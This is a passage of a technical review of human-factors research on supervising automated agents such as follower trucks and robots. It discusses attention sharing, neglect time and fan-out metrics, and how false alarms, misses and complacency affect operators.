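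The students in the first experiment looked at the busiest display less often than Senders's rule requires and at the two quietest more often, if each reset counts as one cycle. Kulomäki and colleagues point out that the psychologist Neville Moray's rule requires only one look per event, and by that standard the students looked at all four displays too often. Moray's rule may well be fairer here, because the pointers moved at a constant speed and one well-timed look would be enough. Following Senders's rule on all four displays would also take 1.4 looks a second, which leaves about 0.7 seconds for each look and any click. The students may have run out of time for the busiest display, though they could have saved some by looking less often at the quiet ones.

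Most of the evidence on payoffs comes from a joystick task. Janssen and Brumby (2015), in *Strategic Adaptation to Task Characteristics, Incentives, and Individual Differences in Dual-Tasking*, had 24 people type strings of digits while keeping a drifting cursor inside a circle. Participants could see only one task at a time and pressed a trigger to switch between them, so the study recorded these switches rather than eye movements. They earned money under a formula that favoured either fast typing or accurate tracking. They did not know the formula, but saw their earnings after each trial.

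People still adapted to the formula. Visits to the typing task averaged 3.3 seconds when the formula favoured typing and 2.0 seconds when it favoured tracking. Visits were also shorter when the cursor drifted faster or the circle was smaller. Fast typists entered more digits per visit but did not stay longer, which suggests that people limited how long they would leave the cursor alone, much as Senders proposed.

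Janssen and Brumby then simulated 229 ways of alternating between the tasks for each participant, to find which would have earned the most. They call the participants' behaviour near optimal, which is fair for the easier conditions. With slow drift, participants chose a strategy within 2 pence of the best on 15 of 20 trials, but with fast drift they did so on fewer than 6.

In *Dividing Attention Between Tasks*, Farmer, Janssen and colleagues (2017) used nearly the same task to find out how people's timing differs from the best strategy. If the cursor left the circle during a visit to the typing task, participants lost half the points from that visit, all of them, or a fixed 500, depending on the condition. The average visit lasted 4.3 seconds with the mildest penalty and 3.1 seconds with the harshest. In five of the six combinations of penalty and drift speed, participants still went back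 to the cursor sooner than the best strategy required. This caution lost them few points, because a wide range of visit lengths earned almost the maximum.

The exception was the hardest combination, fast drift with a 500-point penalty. Participants stayed away from the cursor 0.85 seconds too long on average and scored 323 points, when the best strategy would have earned 1,240. This small delay mattered so much because the risk rises quickly with time away. In the formula Farmer and colleagues used, the chance that a fast-drifting cursor is outside the circle after T seconds is about e^(−6.6/T), which is 4% after 2 seconds and 19% after 4.

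The formula gives the chance that the cursor is outside at the end of the visit, but participants incurred the penalty if it had left at any point, even if it had since returned. The real risk was therefore higher, and the best visits were shorter than calculated. Some of the apparent overchecking in the easier conditions may have been sensible, and the delay in the hardest condition was worse than it appears.

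The 1,240 points are also the best score only for someone who keeps checking the cursor. The 500-point penalty applied once per visit, so a participant could have typed for the whole two minutes without looking at the cursor and lost only 500 points. At the participants' average speed and accuracy, that would have earned about 2,300 points. Participants didn't do this, and few people would want a driver to. A person can therefore fall short of the highest score by behaving responsibly, which is one reason the choice of score weights matters.

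In a second experiment, 30 people had much more practice, with 50 trials each. Those under the harsh penalty settled on visits of 2.7 seconds, when 1.8 would have been best, and earned 48% of the points available. Those under the mild penalty earned 94%. When the penalty then changed for everyone, those who had practised under the harsh penalty kept their short visits. *Strategic predictors of performance in a divided attention task* describes a similar result from Wang, Proctor and Pick, in which people changed strategy when the payoffs changed, but their behaviour still showed traces of the original payoffs.

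Instructions can change priorities too. In an earlier experiment by Janssen and Brumby, people told to put safe driving first while dialling a phone number dialled in shorter bursts. But Jansen, van Egmond and de Ridder (2016), in *Task Prioritization in Dual-Tasking*, found that people also have their own preferences about which task to put first. Their participants combined a high-speed driving game with an auditory memory task, and an instruction about priorities overrode those preferences only after more practice at doing both. A new lead driver may therefore need practice in the truck, with the follower running, before the instruction "the road comes first" has its full effect.

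People in the payoff experiments learned quickly because they saw their score every few seconds or at the end of each short trial. A lead driver gets far less feedback. The Missouri follower usually recovered from a lost GPS signal without help, so most skipped checks would have had no visible consequence. A driver who adapts to feedback as readily as these participants did could learn to check the agent less and less. Checking less often than the real error rate justifies is complacency, and the driver may not discover it until an error has caused damage.

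## How long an agent can be left alone

How often and for how long a driver has to look at an agent depends partly on the agent. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University developed measures of how much attention a robot needs, mainly to estimate how many robots one person could manage.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

The measures pair neglect time, or how long an agent performs acceptably unattended, with interaction time, which is how long the person must attend to the agent to bring it back to good performance. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, combine the two into the share of a person's time that one robot takes:

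Attention demand = interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time)

Free time = 1 − attention demand

Fan-out = 1 ÷ attention demand

Fan-out is the number of similar agents one person can manage. Suppose an agent has 40 seconds of neglect time and 10 seconds of interaction time. Its attention demand is 10 ÷ 50, or 20%, which leaves the person free 80% of the time. Fan-out is 5, because the person can spend 10 seconds on each of four other agents while the first runs for 40 seconds. Olsen and Goodrich point out that driving a car has an attention demand close to 100%, because a car has almost no neglect time.

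An agent's neglect time also depends on what performance counts as acceptable. A follower truck might have a neglect time of 40 seconds if it only has to stay in its lane, but 5 seconds if it also has to keep off wet paint. Slowing an agent down can lengthen its neglect time, because it takes longer to run into a problem, but it then gets less work done.

The Utah researchers did not always define these terms the same way. Olsen and Goodrich prefer "interaction effort" to interaction time, because much of the work happens in the person's head and is hard to time. They use it to compare interfaces and do not claim to measure it in seconds. *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) defines interaction time as the average time needed to bring the robot to peak performance. Its fan-out formula, neglect time ÷ interaction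 time + 1, gives the same number as Olsen and Goodrich's.

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, replace neglect time with activity time, which runs from a command until the robot stops making progress or gets another command. They calculate fan-out as activity time ÷ interaction time, where:

Activity time = neglect time + overlap × interaction time

Overlap is the share of the interaction time in which the robot is also working. It is about 1 for a car, which moves while its driver steers, and 0 for a factory robot that stands still while someone sets it up. If neglect time is 40 seconds and interaction time is 10 seconds, fan-out is 5 with full overlap and 4 with none.

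Neglect time is a better guide than activity time to how long a driver can attend to the road. If a person doesn't trust a robot and watches it work, the robot is active, but the person isn't free to look at anything else.

### Measuring neglect time with a second task

Olsen and Wood consistently overestimated neglect time when they gave a robot a random starting point and a random goal, then timed how long it ran before it got stuck. Videotapes showed that people often redirected a robot before it reached a dead end, and that they set nearby goals when they did not trust it to get around obstacles.

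Crandall and colleagues used a secondary task to control how long people left a robot alone:

1. The person guides a robot towards a goal for as long as they like, then clicks a button to leave it.
2. The software blocks access to that robot for a randomly chosen time, while the person does something else.
3. The person returns and gets the robot working well again.
4. The researchers average many such episodes into two curves, one for how performance falls during neglect and one for how it recovers afterwards.
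5. They choose a minimum level of performance and use the curves to find the neglect time and interaction time that maintain it.

Forty students who had never driven these robots each guided simulated robots through mazes in three ten-minute sessions. The secondary tasks were guiding another robot and doing two-digit sums. Performance was the robot's progress towards its goal as a share of the progress it could have made at top speed on the shortest route.

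The study compared three ways of controlling a robot. In 15 sessions, the person teleoperated the robot with a joystick while it avoided obstacles by itself. In 48 sessions, the person told the robot what to do at the next junction, which Crandall and colleagues call point-to-point control. In the other 57, the person set a series of waypoints for the robot to follow, called scripted control. The software blocked access for 10 seconds with teleoperation, 5 to 30 seconds with point-to-point control and 10 to 60 seconds with scripted control.

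In a fairly simple maze, a scripted robot was still working at about 40% of its capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while performance with the other two methods had fallen to zero or nearly zero. Teleoperated robots recovered fastest once they had the person's attention, but they needed it almost constantly to average even 30% of capacity.

Crandall and colleagues then had eight students drive a real robot through a condemned building, with the video game Tetris as the secondary task. Scripted control again held up better under neglect, but point-to-point control reached higher performance. The robot's estimate of its position was not always exact, so waypoints on the map could end up in the wrong place. Neglect times measured only in simulation, where a robot's position is usually known, may therefore be misleading.

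The researchers also tested whether measurements from a few robots could predict performance with more. They used curves from 13 people to predict how quickly 24 others would finish a search with three simulated robots, under four combinations of control methods. The predicted ranking of the combinations was almost entirely correct, and the predicted times were close in simple worlds. In complex worlds, teams of mostly point-to-point robots finished much faster than predicted. The prediction assumed that each robot's work was independent of the others', but any robot could collect any goal, so participants spread the robots out and ignored those with no goal nearby.

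The results are good evidence that neglect and interaction times can help a designer choose between control methods. They are weaker evidence about driving, because participants could finish helping a robot before turning to anything else, and leaving an arithmetic problem unanswered did no harm. Crandall and colleagues also did not examine how different secondary tasks affect interaction time.

### Fitting the help between looks at the road

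Crandall and colleagues' test for a team of different robots is that each robot's neglect time must be long enough for the person to attend to all the others. Driving can be treated as one of the robots. If an agent needs 10 seconds of help and the driver can look away from the road for only 2.5 seconds, the combination fails the test, even though the agent leaves the driver free 80% of the time.

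The driver could split the help into short glances. Suppose the 10 seconds of help become five glances with 2 seconds of useful work each. Every glance also needs 0.5 seconds for the driver to work out what the agent is doing, and between glances the driver watches the road for 3 seconds. The interaction now lasts:

5 × (2 + 0.5) + 4 × 3 = 24.5 seconds

Adding the 40 seconds of neglect time makes the full cycle 64.5 seconds. The driver's eyes are off the road for 12.5 seconds of that time, or about 19%, but the agent is waiting for help or receiving it for 24.5 seconds, or about 38%.

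| How the driver helps | Length of interaction | Eyes off the road | Agent waiting for or receiving help |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One look of 10 seconds | 10 s | 20% | 20% |
| Five glances, 3 seconds of road between them | 24.5 s | 19% | 38% |
| Five glances, 6 seconds of road between them | 36.5 s | 16% | 48% |

Each round of help takes 2.5 seconds more looking than before, and the percentage falls from 20% to 19% only because the cycle is longer and the agent gets help less often. If the agent can't work while it waits, it works for about 37 minutes of each hour instead of 48. On a busier road, where the driver needs 6 seconds between glances, it works for about 31 minutes.

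A driver can use the time an agent leaves free only if they can interrupt their interaction with it. Attention demand, the share of a person's time the agent takes, doesn't show whether they can. It is 20% both for an agent that needs 1 second of help after every 4 seconds of work and for one that needs 100 seconds after every 400. A driver could manage the 1-second glances, though they would be tiring, but would probably have to pull over to give 100 seconds of help that can't be split.

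A person can more easily pause while helping an agent if the agent stays safe between glances and keeps its instructions. Choosing a route one waypoint at a time could work this way. Teleoperating a robot around a traffic cone is harder to interrupt, unless the robot stops safely whenever the person lets go of the controls. Olsen and Goodrich suggest that a display should keep showing what the person would otherwise have to remember, such as what lies beside or behind the robot. This could shorten the 0.5 seconds the person spends reorienting in each glance.

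In *Attention and Communication*, Nickerson and Skiena (2005) examine help that needs a person's full attention throughout. They cite an earlier study of remote off-road driving in which the average intervention lasted 161 seconds. At that average, an operator who helped three vehicles in turn would leave a fourth unmonitored for more than eight minutes. They suggest that a supervisor could watch many vehicles and pass each intervention to an available operator. In a lead truck, a second person in the cab could take that role, and the driver's free time would then matter much less.

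### Why fan-out estimates are often too high

The basic fan-out formula does not include the time before help begins. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds waiting time. Slides from an MIT course divide waiting time into three parts: the time the operator takes to deal with other vehicles, to respond to a new situation, and to work out and carry out a solution.

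Cummings and Mitchell studied a highly automated system that left the operator to manage only exceptions. They found that delays from lost situation awareness still reduced the predicted number of vehicles by 36%. That reduction would lower a fan-out of 5 to 3.2. A driver watching the road may also take a while to notice that the agent needs help. If noticing takes 10 seconds in the split-glance example, the agent is waiting or receiving help for 34.5 of every 74.5 seconds, or 46% of the time.

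Switching back to an agent takes time on top of the interaction itself. Crandall and colleagues found that a neglected robot's performance did not recover immediately when the person returned to it, and could keep falling while the person worked out what was happening. The person therefore has to return before performance reaches the minimum. A driver who waits until the follower is at the edge of its lane may be too late.

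Olsen and Wood's experiments also suggest that interaction time changes with the rest of the person's work. In their main test, eight people raced to search mazes with three types of simulated robot, all with the same interface. Average fan-out was 1.46 for the simplest robots and 5.11 for the most capable. Dividing activity time by fan-out gave a similar interaction effort for all three types, between 2.77 and 3.06, as the formula predicts. This is only indirect support, because they calculated interaction effort from the formula they were testing.

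When Olsen and Wood made one type of robot faster, fan-out fell from 4.44 to 1.62 and interaction effort fell from 3.51 to 2.53. They attribute the fall in effort to having fewer robots to monitor and switch between. An interaction time measured at a quiet desk may therefore underestimate the time needed by someone who is also driving. A lower-resolution screen that forced people to scroll around the maze raised interaction effort by 25% to 46%, which is a reason to test with the tablet the driver will use.

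Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010) write in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* that the fan-out calculation also leaves out false alarms. If each 50-second cycle contains one false alarm that takes a 2.5-second look, the agent's attention demand rises from 20% to 25%, and fan-out falls from 5 to 4.

The formula also assumes that agents need help independently. Nickerson and Skiena simulated vehicles that needed a human driver for certain parts of a journey, such as traffic circles. The operator could drive only one vehicle at a time, so the vehicles had to set off far enough apart that no two needed the operator at once. The researchers calculated effective fan-out as the time the vehicles would take if they ran one after another, divided by the time they took with the best spacing found.

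| Share of journey needing a human driver | Fan-out from the formula | Simulated, different routes | Simulated, same route |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 3.3 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The formula overestimated the number in every case, and by more when the vehicles shared a route. A lead truck and its follower share a route at a set distance. If two bridges are about 700 feet apart and the follower is 700 feet behind, the lead driver reaches the second bridge just as the follower may lose its GPS signal at the first. If the road narrows at the second bridge, the driver may have to attend to the road and the follower at once. A different following distance could separate the two demands, but the follower also has to stay close enough to protect the crew.

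### What the agent can do and what the person expects

Neglect time measured in actual use depends on both the agent's ability and the person's judgement, so it partly reflects trust. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can operate by itself from the time a person estimates it can. Michael Goodrich, a co-author, helped develop the original measures.

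In their model, the robot's ability sets an upper limit, called potential fan-out, on how many robots one person can manage. The number actually managed also depends on the person's estimate of that ability, and falls further below the limit as the estimate becomes less accurate. A more capable robot therefore brings little benefit if people keep returning to it as often as before.

The older formula illustrates the problem. Suppose an agent can run for 40 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of help, which gives a fan-out of 5. If the driver expects it to last only 20 seconds and returns after 20 seconds, and each visit still takes 10 seconds, attention demand is 33% and fan-out is 3. If the driver expects it to last 60 seconds, the agent waits 20 seconds for help. Entering 60 seconds as the neglect time gives a fan-out of 7, which is more than the agent's ability allows.

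Perkins and colleagues tested the new model against the two most common older ones, both of which overestimated fan-out. *Investigating the Role of Uncertainty in Scalability of Human Multi-Robot Teams* (2025) confirms the improvement in a different test setting and shows that the new model keeps an upper limit after a correction for measurement error, while the older models have none.

Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, reports that the model predicted fan-out "significantly" more accurately across three experiments. That gives the direction of the improvement but not its size, so a designer can't tell from it how many agents the prediction may still be off by. For a driver with a single agent, the model's separation of the agent's ability from the driver's expectations is probably more useful than the fan-out number,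 because it shows whether the agent needs better navigation or the driver needs a better idea of when the agent will fail.

### Telling people which robot needs help

If robots can report that they are stuck, a computer could decide which one the person should help next. The person would no longer have to search for problems, and the system could deal with them in the most efficient order. Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested this idea in two experiments, described in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*. Participants searched for victims in a simulated office building through the robots' cameras. When a robot failed, they had to teleoperate it to its next waypoint.

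In one experiment, 30 people supervised six robots. They had no alarms, a list of every robot with a problem, or one alarm at a time in order of arrival. After a victim came into view, people selected a robot sooner with the full list (a total delay of 1,303 seconds) than with one alarm at a time (1,548 seconds) or no alarms (1,559 seconds). All failures were equally difficult, so one alarm at a time should have worked as well as the list if directing people's attention did no harm. The number of victims found did not differ reliably.

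In the other experiment, 30 people supervised eight robots whose failures took different amounts of time to fix. Always showing the quickest repair first should have maximized the number of repairs, unless people with the full list already chose that order.

| Average result | Full list | Quickest repair first | Order of arrival |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Failures fixed | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.7 |
| Victims seen by a camera but not marked | 15 | 13 | 11 |
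| Total time from selecting a robot to marking a victim | 389 s | 478 s | 583 s |

People told which robot to help did worse than predicted on repairs. Those given the quickest repair first did about as well as those given the full list, while those given repairs in order of arrival did worse. But both groups missed fewer victims than people with the full list and reported less frustration. Lewis and colleagues suggest that choosing and monitoring robots took attention away from the search, while being told which robot to help made it harder to keep track of the situation or conflicted with what the person intended to do. The experiments did not establish which explanation was right.

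Neither experiment combined supervision with continuous manual control. A driver with one agent does not have to choose between robots, but still has to choose when to look. An alarm that requires an immediate response limits that choice. A display that lets the driver respond at the next safe moment is easier to combine with driving, but the agent waits longer, which is less of a problem for a grain cart in a field than for a truck stopped in traffic.

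## What happens when the agent's autonomy or reliability changes

A person should have more attention for other work when an agent steers itself, and less when the agent makes mistakes. The US Army Research Laboratory studied both effects in three experiments in which one person operated a gunnery station and a ground robot at the same time. The Army was planning a tank with a crew of three and a robot for each platoon, but had nobody to operate the robot. In a computer model of the crew's workload, the gunner was overloaded least often, but sometimes stopped searching for targets in order to deal with the robot.

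### When the robot drives itself

Joyner (2006), in *The Effects On Operator Performance And Workload*, tested 20 students in a simulator. Their own vehicle followed its route without their help. They used a joystick to turn the view around it, shot at 10 enemy targets and reported 10 neutral ones aloud. They also answered a spoken question about every 33 seconds. On a second screen they had one of three jobs with the robot:

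- **Monitoring:** the robot drove itself, and the student reported any targets on its video.
- **Semi-autonomous:** the robot drove itself and stopped to scan. The student checked the images, marked targets on a map and sent reports.
- **Teleoperation:** the student drove the robot with a joystick, and also marked and reported its targets.

| Robot task | Gunnery targets found, out of 20 | Dual-task cost | Workload rating |
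|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 13.6 | – | 22.4 |
| Monitoring | 12.2 | 10% | 29.1 |
| Semi-autonomous | 10.0 | 27% | 35.5 |
| Teleoperation | 9.3 | 31% | 43.0 |

Gunnery got worse as students had to do more for the robot, but steering accounts for little of the loss. Scores fell by 1.4 targets when students watched the video, a difference small enough to be chance. They fell by another 2.2 when students had to scan, mark and report, although the robot still drove itself. Steering it by hand lowered scores by only 0.65 more. A follower truck that drives well but requires the driver to log every stop might therefore take nearly as much attention as one the driver has to steer. Steering did raise workload, so the students may have kept up their gunnery by trying harder.

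The students also watched the robot less when it drove itself. They found 35% of the targets along its route when it was semi-autonomous and 52% when they steered it. The difference was smaller at the places where it stopped to scan, and may be due to chance. Steering forces a person to look at the video, while a robot that drives itself lets them look away until it stops. The driver of a lead truck may well treat a follower the same way.

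Gunnery also harmed the robot work. With the semi-autonomous robot, students found 80% of its targets when that was their only job and 68% when they also operated the gun. With the teleoperated robot, the rate fell from 82% to 74%, which may be chance. But these percentages count only the checkpoints that students reached, and with the teleoperated robot they reached about one fewer out of six when they also operated the gun.

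*Robotic Control In A Multi-Task Environment* (Joyner, Chen and McCauley-Bell, 2006) reports the same 80% and 68%, and a 2006 Army report by Jessie Chen and Carla Joyner has matching conditions and findings. All three appear to describe the same experiment.

### Cues that were always right

The laboratory then tested cues to help the gunner find enemy targets. In Chen's *Effectiveness of Concurrent Performance of Military and Robotics Tasks*, 20 students each wore a belt with eight small vibrators. When an enemy target appeared near their vehicle, the belt vibrated on the side where the target was. In some runs, an icon on the gunnery screen also showed the direction. The cues were never wrong, but they covered only enemy targets, so students had to find the neutral ones by themselves.

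Students found more than 84% of the enemy targets with the cues, far more than without them. With the cues, they also found more targets using the teleoperated robot, answered more of the spoken questions correctly and rated their workload lower. This is good evidence that help with one task can free attention for another.

But students found only 28% of the neutral targets with the cues, compared with 45% without them. They found the fewest with vibration alone, perhaps because checking the icon meant looking at the gunnery screen. Since the belt vibrated when they needed to look, they probably looked less at other times. A follower that reports every lost GPS signal could have the same effect on a driver, who might then miss the follower drifting over wet paint while the signal is good.

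### False alarms and misses

Real warning systems make mistakes, and designers have some choice about which kind. A more sensitive alarm misses fewer errors but gives more false alarms.

These mistakes affect both **compliance**, which is acting on a warning, and **reliance**, which is leaving the system unchecked while it gives no warning. In 2001, Joachim Meyer proposed that false alarms reduce compliance and misses reduce reliance. To see why, suppose a follower makes an error in 5 out of 100 minutes, and the designer can choose between two alarm settings.

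| | Sensitive alarm | Quiet alarm |
|---|---:|---:|
| Errors signalled | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| False alarms | 20 | 0 |
| Chance that an alarm is real | 20% | 100% |
| Chance of an error in a minute without an alarm | 0% | 3% |

With the sensitive alarm, the driver can ignore the follower until the alarm sounds. But four out of five alarms are false, so the driver may start to respond late or not at all, which makes supervision worse. With the quiet alarm, every warning deserves a response, but silence is only weak evidence that all is well, so the driver has to keep checking the follower, which takes attention away from driving.

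If each look takes 1.5 seconds, responding to all 20 false alarms takes 30 seconds of the 100 minutes, while checking every 10 seconds because the alarm might miss something takes 15 minutes. False alarms can still harm driving because they come at moments the driver does not choose, for example just as a car ahead brakes.

**Complacency** means relying on a system more than its real error rate warrants. A driver who never checks between warnings may be complacent with the quiet alarm but not with the sensitive one, because in this example there is nothing to find between the sensitive alarm's warnings.

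Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested the distinction in 2006 with people who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures. According to the summary in *The Effects of Imperfect Automation on Concurrent Performance* (Chen and Terrence, 2008), false alarms affected compliance and misses affected reliance, largely independently of each other.

A year later, Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley got a different result. Their participants did a manual tracking task while an imperfect aid helped them watch for system failures. False alarms hurt the aided task more than misses did, and hurt the tracking task at least as much. False alarms also reduced both reliance and compliance, which Dixon and colleagues attributed to a general loss of trust. Someone who has heard ten false alarms may also stop trusting that silence means all is well, even if the alarm has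 never missed a failure. If so, a design that accepts many false alarms so that the driver never has to check would fail, because the driver would check anyway.

### Cues that were wrong 40% of the time

Chen and Terrence tested 24 students at the gunnery station. Each student did three 15-minute runs, with the robot monitored, semi-autonomous or teleoperated. Each run had 10 enemy targets. Half the students used a cueing system prone to false alarms, which signalled all 10 targets but gave 8 false alarms. The other half used one prone to misses, which signalled 2 of the 10 and gave no false alarms. Chen and Terrence rated both systems as 60% reliable, and the experimenters told the students that the cues were unreliable.

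The scores below are percentages of targets found, or of spoken questions answered correctly.

| Cues and robot task | Enemy targets, gunnery | Neutral targets, gunnery | Robot's targets | Spoken questions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| False alarms, monitoring | 77.5 | 32.5 | 90.8 | 80.2 |
| False alarms, semi-autonomous | 55.1 | 44.2 | 63.9 | 77.3 |
| False alarms, teleoperation | 64.4 | 31.9 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
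| Misses, monitoring | 60.8 | 58.3 | 90.6 | 87.0 |
| Misses, semi-autonomous | 53.3 | 46.7 | 74.2 | 81.2 |
| Misses, teleoperation | 50.0 | 41.3 | 63.7 | 80.5 |

The average workload rating was 61 for monitoring, 70 for the semi-autonomous robot and 78 for teleoperation.

Students with false alarms found about 66% of the enemy targets on average, compared with 55% for those with misses, although the theory predicted that they would do worse on this aided task. This doesn't necessarily contradict the theory, because their cues pointed to every enemy target, while the miss-prone cues pointed to only two. Students with false alarms still fell well short of the 84% that others had reached with perfect cues, so they probably ignored some warnings or lost time on false ones. Students with misses found between five and six targets although the system signalled only two, so they can't always have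 taken its silence to mean that no target was there.

Neither system signalled the neutral targets, so the share students found is a rough measure of how much they looked at the gunnery screen. Students whose system produced misses found 49% on average, close to the 45% that students in the earlier experiment found without any cues. Students whose system produced false alarms found 36%. This fits the theory's prediction that misses make people keep looking for themselves, but the difference could be due to chance.

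The theory predicts that misses should harm the robot task more than false alarms do. This happened with teleoperation, where students found 64% of the robot's targets with miss-prone cues and 77% with false-alarm-prone cues. There was no difference with monitoring, and with the semi-autonomous robot scores were higher with miss-prone cues, though not reliably. Chen and Terrence conclude that misses harm the other task only when that task is demanding. That may be right, but they proposed it after seeing the results, and it rests on one comparison between two groups of 12. Which system looks better overall also depends on how the scores are weighted.

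Teleoperation is the condition most like driving a lead truck, because students steered one vehicle by hand while an imperfect alarm monitored events elsewhere. But the robot score counts targets found, so it doesn't show whether students steered badly, left the route or hit anything.

The experiment also differs from a driver's situation because students did not drive their own vehicle. The unreliable cues were for the gunnery task, and the robot's driving never became less reliable, so the results concern a faulty alarm more than a faulty agent. As in Joyner's experiment, the robot conditions also differed in reporting duties. Students in the monitoring condition only had to speak, while the others had to mark a map and send reports. Gunnery was worse with the semi-autonomous robot than with monitoring, but autonomy can't explain the drop because the robot drove itself in both conditions.

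Several publications report this experiment, so the later papers are not independent confirmation. Chen's chapter has the same 24 students, test statistics and workload averages. *Concurrent performance of military tasks and robotics tasks* (Chen, 2009) describes the same comparison, and *Individual Differences In Human-Robot Interaction In A Military Multitasking Environment* (Chen, 2011) presents the whole programme as three experiments.

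### Is an aid below 70% reliability worse than none?

Wickens and Dixon synthesized earlier experiments in 2005 and estimated that automation for diagnosing problems helps people only if it is at least about 70% reliable. Below that, people did worse than with no aid. Both of the laboratory's unreliable systems were 60% reliable, so by this estimate they should have made performance worse.

Chen and Terrence did not test students without cues, so their experiment can't settle this. But Joyner's students searched for the same number of enemy and neutral targets without cues. The table shows the share of all 20 gunnery targets, enemy and neutral, that each group found.

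| Robot task | No cues | Cues with false alarms | Cues with misses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Monitoring | 61% | 55% | 60% |
| Semi-autonomous | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Teleoperation | 47% | 48% | 46% |

The unreliable cues made almost no difference to the total, except perhaps for false alarms during monitoring. This comparison is rough, because the students were different people and Joyner's also had to fire at some distant targets on command, but it suggests that 60% reliable cues were about as good as none, which is a little better than the estimate implies. The cues may also have helped in a way the total doesn't show. Students who got false alarms found about twice as many enemy targets as neutral ones in two of the three conditions, and a gunner would usually accept missing some neutral targets to find more enemy ones.

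The 70% figure also depends on how events are counted. Chen and Terrence counted 20 events in each run, 10 with an enemy target and 10 without. Each system got 8 of them wrong, so its reliability was 60%. If they had divided the 15-minute run into 90 intervals of 10 seconds and counted every correct silence as a success, the same 8 mistakes would have made the systems 91% reliable. A manufacturer's reliability figure therefore can't be compared with 70% unless events were counted the same way for both.

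The estimate is also limited to aids that detect or diagnose something, so it doesn't show how reliably an agent has to drive. A follower that stayed in its lane 70% of the time would be useless. For the alarm that monitors the follower, 70% is a reasonable warning sign, but a designer would learn more from the number of missed errors and the number of false alarms per hour.

### Missing failures while busy with something else

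The best-known experiment on complacency is closer to the driver's situation, because people had a continuous manual task and the automation itself failed. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) tested 40 people on a simple flight simulation. In the main experiment, participants kept a target centred with a joystick and managed fuel, while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and dealt with malfunctions. When the system failed to deal with one, participants were supposed to notice and step in.

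The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every 10 minutes for others. Participants caught about 33% of the automation's failures when its reliability was constant and about 82% when it changed, a gap that appeared after about 20 minutes. In a separate experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch caught nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability changed.

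So monitoring was poor only when reliability stayed constant and the person had other work to do; boredom or hard-to-read gauges alone don't explain it. Both conditions hold when someone drives while supervising a follower that behaves the same way all night, and a shift lasts far longer than 20 minutes. The comparison is limited because a gauge is easier to judge than a truck's path, and a joystick task carries no danger.

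Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures alone. A person with several things to watch can't look at them all constantly. If a system rarely fails, the best strategy is to look at it rarely, and someone who follows that strategy perfectly will still miss some failures. To show complacency, an experimenter has to work out how often the person should have looked and then show that they looked less often than that.

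The time needed to catch each error shows how strong this objection can be. A driver who looks at the follower for 1.5 seconds every 10 seconds, so as to catch every error in time, spends 9 minutes of each hour looking away from the road. That is 9 minutes per error if the follower makes one error an hour, and 90 minutes if it makes one every ten hours. Looking away for 90 minutes would not be worthwhile to prevent a smear of wet paint, but it would be to stop a truck drifting towards a work crew. The same infrequent checking may therefore be sensible in the first case and dangerous in the second.

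The objection is weaker against the 1993 experiment, where failures were not rare. Even at its more reliable setting, the automation missed one malfunction in eight. People who caught only a third of its failures were probably checking too little, especially as others with the same manual tasks caught 82%. But the objection applies to much of the other evidence. Chen and Terrence did not record where their students looked, so they inferred reliance from the number of targets found. A student may have missed a target because they trusted the cue when it gave no alert, or because the robot left them no time to look. An explanation of the cue's weaknesses would be likely to help only in the first case.

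### Who copes better

Chen and Terrence thought that differences between people might explain why earlier studies disagreed about false alarms and misses. Before the runs, they gave students a questionnaire about their ability to concentrate and switch between tasks (perceived attentional control), then divided them into high and low scorers. The percentages of enemy targets found, shown below, are averaged over the three robot tasks from the subgroup results in their report.

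| Attentional control | Cues with false alarms | Cues with misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Low | 73% (5 students) | 50% (7 students) |
| High | 60% (7 students) | 62% (5 students) |

Low scorers did much better with false alarms than with misses. Chen and Terrence suggest that low scorers followed the cues in both cases because they found it hard to do several things at once. That worked when the cues pointed to every target but failed when the cues missed most of them. High scorers trusted their own searching more. Yet both groups reported similar trust in the system, so asking drivers about their trust may poorly predict whether they will check a follower.

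With miss-prone cues, low scorers also got worse as the robot became more demanding. They found 60% of enemy targets while monitoring, 49% with the semi-autonomous robot and 40% with teleoperation. High scorers stayed between 60% and 64%. Chen interprets the low scorers' decline as complacency under a heavy load, but people who are slow to switch tasks would show the same decline if they ran out of time.

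The 2008 report concludes that false alarms do more harm than misses to people with high attentional control. For enemy targets, the evidence is a difference of 2 percentage points, and the later chapter more cautiously describes these students as performing at a similar level with both kinds of cue. One student with miss-prone cues found 80% to 90% of the enemy targets in every run. Without that student, the remaining four average 57%, and false alarms no longer look worse. The report also claims a reliable effect on neutral targets, but its test statistic, 3.6, is below the value of about 4.5 normally needed with so few people. The robot results do support the conclusion, but only narrowly.

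The advantage of false alarms for low scorers holds up better. One of the five found every enemy target in all three runs, but the other four still found 66% of them on average, compared with 50% for low scorers with misses. The finding is plausible, but nobody should use it to select drivers until a study repeats it with larger groups and measures attention directly instead of by self-report. In Joyner's experiment, attentional control had no clear relationship with gunnery.

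The evidence for spatial ability, or skill at picturing how objects and directions relate, is more consistent. In all three experiments, students who scored higher on spatial tests found more targets at the gunnery station, although in Joyner's experiment this was true of a compass directions test and not of a test that involved comparing rotated cubes. However, all three experiments used students at one university and much the same simulator.

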